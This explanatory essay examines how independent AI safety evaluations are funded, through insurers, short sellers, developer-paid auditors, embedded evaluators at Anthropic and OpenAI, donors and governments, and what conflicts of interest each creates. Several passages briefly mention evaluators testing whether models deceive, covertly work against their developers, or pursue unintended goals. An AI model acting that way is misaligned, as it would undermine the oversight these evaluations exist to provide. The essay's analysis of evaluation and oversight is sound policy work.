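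An insurer can profit from research that makes everyone safer, even when the results are public. If a $6 million research project would cut the whole market's claims by $40 million, an insurer with 20% of the market would save $8 million and could pay for the whole project itself. An insurer with 5% would save only $2 million. Insurers keep these savings only until competition forces premiums down.

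Insurers have paid for such work before. In 1894, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because they were worried about fires from new electrical equipment. UL wrote safety standards and tested products against them. After the Second World War, American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from the 2010–2016 model years than in those from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the IIHS ratings prompted.

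*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which has the same lead author, explains why this worked for cars. A few large insurers could agree to share the cost much more easily than millions of drivers could, and they could capture more of the benefit than competing carmakers could. It also describes such cooperation as the exception. Insurers sometimes protect themselves by keeping damaging information out of court instead. Some cyber insurers, for example, hire lawyers who help clients hide what went wrong in a breach.

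UL later lost its insurer funding and now charges manufacturers for testing. Like the bond raters, it was first paid by the users of its findings and is now paid by the companies it assesses. Anyone can see which products carry the UL mark, but manufacturers can't use the mark without paying for the test, and many shops and insurers won't accept a product without it. UL can therefore make its conclusions public and still get paid. The drawback is that when the maker of a safe product can't afford the test, buyers can't tell that the product is safe.

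### How far AI insurance pays for testing

Several companies now sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that covers up to $50 million and requires an audit against AIUC's own standard. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and Testudo began selling cover to mid-sized businesses that month. HSB, owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March.

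AIUC's standard requires a company to reach set scores on technical tests, which outside testers run every quarter. An insurer can also use the results to help set its price. Evaluators earn real money from these tests, though the insurer's customer may end up paying for them as a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers either run such tests or require them.

But these policies and tests mostly concern businesses that build or use AI agents, and they cover failures such as invented facts and leaked data. AIUC's standard has no requirements for the developers of the underlying models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses that start with a fault in one of those models, because one fault could hit thousands of customers at once. They also expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for disasters costing more than $50 billion, such as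 an AI-assisted biological attack. Insurers would then have little reason to pay for tests of either risk.

In March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that don't mention AI, so they were carrying the risk without pricing it. Many have responded by excluding AI altogether, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of the exclusions filed.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to set up an AI equivalent of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to study failures that spread between many agents. They estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide work on such failures full-time. Their case for a shared institute is reasonable, but some of them work for a company that would benefit from a larger insurance market. In 2026 insurers are paying for more testing of particular products, but they provide very little of the money for dangerous-capability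 evaluations. Businesses that don't buy a policy, and people an AI system might hurt, usually can't see the test results used to set the premium.

### Betting against the company

Someone who finds a flaw can also profit from it by short selling, without selling the finding to anyone who needs it. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and later buys them back to return them, keeping the difference if the price has fallen. This is the most literal form of the Grossman–Stiglitz mechanism, because trading profits pay for the research. The short seller needs secrecy only while placing the bet, and then benefits from having as many people as possible read the finding.

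In 2016 the security company MedSec found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, including pacemakers and the transmitters that patients keep at home. It took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, instead of telling the manufacturer. Their deal tied MedSec's pay to the success of Muddy Waters' bet against St. Jude's shares. Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August, and the shares fell about 5% that day.

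St. Jude denied the claims. Within days, researchers at the University of Michigan found that some of the evidence for one attack had an innocent explanation, and in September St. Jude sued both companies. In January 2017, however, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that attackers could exploit the home transmitter to interfere with a patient's device, and St. Jude released a fix. Later that year the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The agency knew of no patients harmed by an attack. MedSec had found a real problem, but its partner had a financial reason to make it sound as bad as possible.

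A short seller who spends $6 million on a study needs a $120 million position to recover that cost if the shares fall by 5%, and a $1.2 billion position if they fall by only 0.5%. Both figures exclude the cost of borrowing the shares. The profit depends on how much the news surprises investors and how much money the short seller can raise. The number of people the flaw could hurt affects the profit only if investors expect that harm to cost the company money.

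Among the leading AI developers, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, as are Microsoft and Amazon. They are so large that bad news about one model may hardly affect the share price. Still, Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% in a day in February 2023 after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot getting a fact about a telescope wrong. Investors were probably worried about Google falling behind Microsoft, not about safety. Two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and an evaluator's findings would be more likely to move those prices.

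OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies at the start of 2026, and investors can't easily short shares that don't trade on an exchange. Shorting a public shareholder such as Microsoft is a poor substitute. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, or roughly 3% of Microsoft's market value, so a finding that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would directly cut Microsoft's by only about 0.3%.

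The law also limits which research short selling can fund. American investors can generally trade on research they have done themselves from public sources, but an auditor who promised a developer confidentiality can't trade on its findings. Short selling could therefore pay for tests that anyone with access to a released model can run, but not for an audit of internal systems. It could fund research into a weakness that all developers share only if investors expect the news to hurt some of them.

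When a short seller's bet succeeds, the finding becomes public and free to everyone, unlike a finding sold by subscription. But the people at risk hear nothing until the short seller has placed the bet. St. Jude's patients and their doctors learned of the weaknesses at the same time as investors, more than four months before a fix for the transmitter was available.

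## When the developer pays its own evaluator

Subscribers, insurers and short sellers all need the findings to stay private for a while, but a developer that pays for a report on its own model usually wants customers and regulators to read it. The developer also loses little if rivals read it. Under this developer-pays arrangement, the company being assessed chooses and pays its evaluator. The evaluator loses no money if the report leaks, but its income depends on the company it is judging.

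### What the developer buys

In an earlier example, customers would pay $50 million for a model they knew to be sound and nothing for a faulty one, and 80% of models were sound. If nobody tests the models, customers pay $40 million for each. A developer with a sound model can gain $10 million by hiring an evaluator that customers trust. Rivals can read the report for free, but they can't use it to raise their own prices, because it is about someone else's model.

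The report is valuable only while customers believe it. Suppose the evaluator starts clearing half of the faulty models. Out of every 100 models, it clears 80 sound ones and 10 faulty ones, so a cleared model is worth about $44 million to customers. If it clears all the faulty models, a cleared model is worth $40 million, the same as an untested one, so the report adds no value. Developers as a group therefore benefit from a strict evaluator. But a developer with a faulty model gets nothing after a strict report and $44 million after a lenient one.

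A developer may also need a report to operate legally. It can't satisfy the Illinois audit law by pointing to a rival's audit, so it will pay for its own even if no customer ever reads it. This gives auditors a very secure income, but they have little need to earn customers' trust by keeping their standards high. A developer that only needs the document has reason to look for the cheapest and least demanding auditor the law will accept.

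Either motive leads a developer to pay only for findings about itself, because no customer or regulator asks a particular developer for research into methods that all developers use.

### The price of honesty

Suppose an evaluator makes $1 million a year in profit from one developer and expects the work to last five years. It then finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault plainly, the developer will hire someone else. If it shades the report, by wording the finding so mildly that readers miss it, it keeps the contract but has a 10% chance of being caught. Ignoring interest, the contract is worth $5 million, so an evaluator that cares only about money stays honest if

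p × F ≥ 5

where p is the chance of being caught and F is the total cost of being caught, in millions of dollars. If p is 0.1, F must be at least $50 million. Up to $5 million of that can be the contract itself, which the evaluator would probably lose. The rest has to come from fines, lawsuits and lost business elsewhere.

Few specialist AI evaluators have that much to lose. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, set out to raise $13 million for two years of work. An evaluator that could lose only $13 million would be deterred only if its chance of being caught were at least 38%. That chance may be quite low, because a developer can replace a model before anyone else looks for the fault.

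Very large penalties also frighten honest evaluators, who sometimes miss things. Suppose a court would wrongly punish 2% of honest reports. Shading a report would then raise the risk of punishment by only eight percentage points, so the penalty would have to rise to $62.5 million to deter it. An honest evaluator would lose an average of $1.25 million per report to mistaken penalties, more than it earns from the developer in a year.

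It is often easier to make the contract depend less on the verdict. Let k be how much more likely the evaluator is to lose the contract after a plain report than after a shaded one. The condition becomes

F ≥ 5k / p

| Extra chance that a plain report costs the contract | Penalty needed if the chance of being caught is 10% | Penalty needed if it is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $50 million | $10 million |
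| 50% | $25 million | $5 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $1 million |
| 0% | none | none |

Many evaluators care about more than money, and some would report the fault whatever the consequences for them. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer chooses whom to hire. If honest evaluators differ in how strict they are, the less strict ones will get more of the work, and reports will become more lenient even if no one deliberately softens them.

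The threat of ruin doesn't always keep an auditor honest either. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001, and a jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing the investigation. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that year, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen had yearly revenue of around $9 billion, and it risked its survival for a client that paid it about $52 million a year. One case doesn't show how many other auditors the same threat kept honest.

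### Bond ratings before and after the payer changed

Bond-rating agencies provide a rare test of what happens when the payer changes but the evaluator stays the same. Moody's started charging bond issuers around 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated the same bonds for different customers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares S&P's ratings of about 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

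The increase was limited to bonds from issuers likely to bring S&P larger fees and to bonds of lower credit quality. We would expect this if the agency were trying to please the customers who mattered most to its income.

A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. When investors paid, S&P may have rated bonds too low, since a low rating makes the issuer offer more interest, which benefits investors who buy the bonds. In a 2014 paper on both agencies' switches, Samuel Bonsall found that ratings reflected companies' later performance better once issuers paid, possibly because issuers share more private information with an agency they pay. AI developers might likewise share more with evaluators they pay, and outsiders can't see internal models without the developer's cooperation. Evaluators paid by the developer may therefore be both better informed and more lenient, and we can't tell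 from the bond studies which effect would be larger for safety tests.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned some plants to a different auditing system. Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid directly.

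Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of 473 plants, 233 got the new system and 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors got a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit.
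- Independent technical teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a backcheck.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the backchecks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. Backchecks put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass, not just measuring badly.

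Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as within the limit. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants with the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors. These plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution varied between plants), mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

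In the model's terms, random assignment and central payment lower k, and backchecks raise p. We can't separate their effects in the experiment because the plants got all three at once. The higher fee may have mattered too, since an auditor whose fee is too low to cover a measurement has to invent one. The accuracy bonus began a year later, so comparing the two years hints at its effect. But by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the backchecks were real, and the comparison doesn't distinguish that from the effect of the bonus.

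The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that changing the payer is enough. It didn't test a system in which auditors were paid from a pool but plants still chose them.

Backchecks of soot measurements are also easier than backchecks of AI evaluations. A technical team can return to a chimney and measure it again, and an evaluator can rerun an AI benchmark for tens of thousands of dollars. But the most ambitious AI evaluations of 2026 involve judgements based on weeks of conversations inside a company, which a second team can't cheaply repeat.

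### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as a partner on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and checking whether models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

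The $1 billion is an investment, not a fee. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a commitment, but Anthropic says only that the companies expect to invest it. Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, about 30 times what AVERI planned to spend. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, so investors apparently thought the deal was good for business.

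Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. This is a fair reason to start with developer money, though it gives no date for stopping.

Accenture's other ties to Anthropic may create a larger conflict of interest than the fee. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models and that the two companies would form a business group built around Claude. Stanciuc points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture makes money by helping other businesses use the models it is evaluating, so an alarming report could hurt its own sales.

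Accenture has yearly revenue of about $70 billion, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's evaluation fees and could easily pay the model's $50 million penalty. But that figure was based on only $1 million a year at stake. If a frank report also put $20 million a year of Claude-related profit at risk for five years, the penalty would have to be over $1 billion to deter shading. A large firm has more to lose if it is caught shading a report, but it can also have more business at risk from an honest one.

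Anthropic chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI. That knowledge is useful, but it is less obviously relevant to judging whether an unreleased model would work against its developer.

### Evaluators that take no fee

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic named METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, as additional evaluators of its models. METR would get employee-like access. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It set out what it wants from evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

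Unlike Accenture, METR is funded mostly by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does use many free tokens from these companies. Anthropic also gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar problems. Goodfire will analyse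 what happens inside the models.

| Evaluator | Developer | Who pays for the evaluator's staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic, alongside Accenture's own investment |
| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | METR, mostly from donations |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Transluce |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Unclear |

Transluce's terms are the clearest. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* rules out any payment to Transluce or its staff for the six-week pilot, while OpenAI covers computing, devices and temporary workspace. As the Hugging Face investigation showed, free computing can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. But it only helps the evaluator do the work, so it is much less tempting than profit.

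In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Goodfire's role closer to ordinary contract work. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A developer has good reason to pay for help debugging its own training even if the public never hears about it, so this part of the programme hardly needs a solution to free riding. The arrangement also gives the public little reason to treat Goodfire as an independent check.

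### What a developer controls without paying

An evaluator that takes no money from the developer still needs the developer's permission to access its models. For a nonprofit whose purpose is to study the strongest models, losing access could be as bad as losing a contract. A donor can bring the fee to zero, but k stays above zero if a frank report makes the developer less likely to invite the evaluator back.

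In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI approves each person who works on site and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. Transluce gets privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

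Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. The public could therefore read a reassuring report on the released models while only OpenAI, the committee and Transluce know of a serious problem in a newer internal one.

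According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm.

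Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used the right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's account of how OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo's team of six unable to answer its main questions.

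Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in the same article that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

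Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but that they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right. A narrow pilot can still find a serious fault, but we shouldn't be quick to take comfort if it finds nothing.

METR, which was not paid for its work at Anthropic, found that one section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same section of the August report. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have left out the second point.

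METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the report includes Anthropic's explanation that the information could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

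Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since details of how a laboratory speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where they would most like to check it, and METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A donor-funded evaluator is easier to trust because it has no fee to lose, but readers still can't see what was removed.

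### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum, which works on standards for outside evaluation, published an open letter on what embedded evaluation should require. More than 100 people signed, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

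- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. Developers shouldn't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
- Each developer should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms. Developers may remove information only for a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
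- Developers shouldn't retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that they can expect to keep even then.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior staff who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write such terms down. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among its early adopters. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

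Accenture's other business with Anthropic looks like a clear problem under these conditions. Anthropic could reply that a strict rule would exclude most firms large enough to do the work at scale, leaving a few small nonprofits to cover every developer. The rule would also make evaluation more expensive, since the new firms would have to learn what consultants already know. These are good arguments for a transition period, but they don't reduce the conflict of interest.

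An evaluator's contract could satisfy the ban on payments that depend on findings even if its renewal depends on them. In the model, the evaluator earns $1 million a year whatever it reports, but the developer's decision to renew the contract depends on the findings. The letter's demand for secure funding addresses this problem but leaves open who would provide the money.

Asking for several evaluators is more effective, provided that all of them publish. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and three honest evaluators each have an independent 70% chance of finding it. If all three publish, the public learns of the fault 97% of the time. If the developer could commission all three and publish only the most favorable report, it would have a clean one to publish 66% of the time. The evaluators and their fees are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from who controls publication.

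Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, criticized the condition on access in October, arguing that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported. The letter asks for technical expertise and openness about methods, but not for tests that someone else could repeat, like those that made the backchecks in Gujarat possible.

Developers can also object that giving outsiders the same access as senior staff is a security risk, and that some secrets would still be valuable after a short delay. The letter allows companies to protect both security and intellectual property, but the phrase "critical interests" is broad enough that Anthropic could argue it covers its removals from METR's assessment. The time limit would then matter most, because readers would eventually see the evidence.

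Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. Better access wouldn't solve this problem. The Forum's conditions would let evaluators speak directly to a company's board, but wouldn't require the board to act.

Many of the people who signed the letter work for evaluators, which would gain from wider access and secure funding. Their demands therefore deserve careful scrutiny, although several of the conditions also restrict the evaluators themselves. In practice, evaluators have little power to insist on these conditions. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity in September, and in November Transluce accepted narrower access and a ban on publishing results about internal models. If it had refused, another evaluator might have accepted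 the same terms, or OpenAI might have gone without one.

### The annual audit in Illinois

SB 315, the Illinois audit law, will require large developers to get a new audit every year from 2028. This will give evaluators somewhat more bargaining power, because a developer that rejects every auditor's terms will be breaking the law.

An annual audit requirement also creates the repeat fees in the model, because the developer must hire an auditor again next year and this year's auditor wants to be rehired. SB 315 includes rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, but such rules can't remove this conflict while the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Banning an auditor from owning the developer's shares, for example, wouldn't make the auditor want the $5 million contract any less.

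Regulators of financial auditing have had longer to work on this problem. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years, and moved the hiring of the auditor from the managers whose accounts it checks to a committee of independent directors. These rules reduce what an auditor can lose by being frank but don't eliminate it, because the company still pays the auditor and the same firm can keep the client for decades.

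For AI, a rule like the ban on other services would cover relationships like Accenture's with Anthropic. A committee of directors would help less if the directors shared the managers' interest in a quick release. Illinois could go further by keeping a list of qualified auditors and assigning one to each developer at random, with developers still paying for the audits. An auditor's chance of getting work the next year would then no longer depend on whether the developer liked its report. The state would also need to pay for some repeat tests, since an auditor with nothing to gain from slanting a report might still save money by testing less thoroughly.

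## Donors and governments as payers

Donors and governments can pay for a finding because other people will gain from it, whereas customers, insurers and developers pay because they expect to gain themselves. Donors and governments don't need the finding to be excludable, since every extra reader adds to the benefit they paid for. A leak that would ruin a seller doesn't harm these funders unless the finding is dangerous to publish.

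The earlier $6 million study was worth $40 million to the public. A donor who values each dollar of that benefit at 15 cents gets $6 million of value from the study and breaks even, so a donor who values it more highly should fund the study. If the donor also counts the $10 million that the five developers would gain, the break-even value falls to 12 cents.

In practice donors are choosier, because they could spend the money on something else. The study returns about $8 of benefit per dollar, so a donor who knows of a vaccination programme that returns $10 will fund the vaccines first. Donors also need to consider whether someone else would fund the study. If one developer would have funded it anyway, the gift only saves that developer $6 million. Donations therefore do the most good when they fund research that nobody else has a reason to pay for, such as studies of widely used training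 methods.

### How METR pays its bills

Donations provide most of METR's funding. METR says its first large-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, an initiative based at the conference organiser TED. In 2024 the project backed a joint plan by METR and the think tank RAND, with about $17 million going to METR. The other donors METR names include people from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, Longview Philanthropy, which collects money from many donors, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

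METR takes nothing from AI companies except free use of their models, and it has become stricter about gifts from the companies' staff. An earlier fundraising note, METR's *FYI*, welcomed donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was generous, since an evaluator that got 45% of its income from the staff of a few developers would hesitate to upset them. METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out any gift made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

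The stricter rule turns away some of METR's likeliest donors, because developers' employees include many people who are both rich and worried about AI. METR competes with developers for researchers, and in its earlier note it described fundraising as one of the limits on hiring while AI companies' pay was soaring. As METR words it, the rule covers employees but doesn't mention investors in AI companies or former employees who kept their shares.

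### AVERI and Epoch AI

AVERI, a nonprofit that works on audit standards, had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal by January 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) names eight of its funders, including the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and the insurer AIUC. AVERI also accepts gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers, provided they aren't executives. Its founder, Miles Brundage, thinks such people "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

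AVERI told Kahn that it didn't plan to conduct audits itself, so it has less need than METR to refuse these gifts. Donors can't buy a favourable audit from it, but the standards may still suit the people who paid for them. AIUC, for example, sells insurance policies that require audits, so it gains if audits become normal.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, publishes the size of most of the larger donations it receives. Its *Funders* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, the latest for $22.7 million. The nine grants total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donation money whose amounts Epoch AI discloses.

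Epoch AI also sells its services. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and developed a mathematics benchmark with funding from OpenAI. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and uses the profit mainly for public research. It also invests part of its funds in AI and chip companies, because it expects the shares to do well in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible way to protect its budget, but it means Epoch AI benefits financially when the industry does well.

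| | METR | AVERI | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main income | Donations from many sources | Donations from many sources | Donations, mostly from Coefficient Giving |
| Support from developers | Free use of models | None listed | Fees for evaluations and research |
| Gifts from developers' staff | Refuses them | Accepts them from non-executives | No rule on its funders page |

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

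An evaluator that refuses company money can still have ties to AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the open letter on embedded evaluation. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member, previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy.

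Some of the main backers of AI safety funders have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first major funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn is a main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences. All three funders have given money to Epoch AI. METR names two of them as supporters, and AVERI names one.

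METR's own test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test and thinks most people would if the companies sold oil or tobacco. He expects the objection that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions.

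Moving the shares to a charity helps because the donor no longer gets richer if the company does well. But the charity has more to give away when the shares rise, so its staff may still prefer good news about the company.

A stronger reply is that a donor with a motive also needs a way to act on it. Suppose a donor holds $500 million of a developer's shares and a harsh report would cut their value by 1%. The donor would lose $5 million, as much as the evaluator's contract was worth in the earlier example. An evaluator that gets 10% of its income from that donor can publish and look for the money elsewhere, but one that gets 96% can't. The criticism is therefore more serious for Epoch AI than for an evaluator with many donors of similar size. METR may be such an evaluator, but it names its donors without giving amounts, so readers can't check.

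METR's record also counts in its favour, since it found one of Anthropic's risk arguments inadequate even though some of METR's funders had links to Anthropic investors. This doesn't rule out subtler influence, because outsiders don't see which studies an evaluator decided not to start.

The comparison with tobacco is also loose. Bak-Coleman's example is a foundation that the tobacco company Philip Morris funded itself. METR is closer to a health charity whose donor owns tobacco shares, which is uncomfortable but less direct. If METR's current donors withdrew, developers would be the most likely to replace them, so it makes more sense to look for additional payers than to turn the existing donors away.

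Donors probably have more influence over which questions evaluators study than over what they find. A donor who worries most about losing control of AI will pay for tests of that risk before tests of, say, discrimination in hiring. If several evaluators share a donor, they may share its blind spots. In the earlier example, three evaluators working independently found a fault 97% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that the fault is a kind their shared donor never pays anyone to look for, the rate falls to 78%, and adding a fourth evaluator with the same donor barely raises it.

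When many evaluators depend on a few donors, they can also lose their funding all at once. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed more than $130 million that year, partly to AI safety. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably wouldn't honour many of its grants.

### Two government institutes

A government can draw on a whole country's taxes, so it depends less on a few rich people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *About* page lists a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. AISI tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and studies ways to make models safer. It publishes technical papers and a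 report on AI trends, and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, almost two years of its existing budget. The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, up to twice the government's contribution. The conflict of interest is limited because the laboratory's main job isn't to judge those companies' models, but even a public laboratory may come to depend on developers' goodwill.

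AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Anthropic expects to spend twenty times the center's allocation on its partnership with Accenture.

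*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) also puts the center's budget at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put it at $11 million and describe a request to raise it to $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The center would use the money to lead American testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse Chinese models and track AI progress. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. The think tank IFP estimates that the center has $15 million to operate with and needs at least $84 million a year, or at least three times the requested $28 million, to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan.

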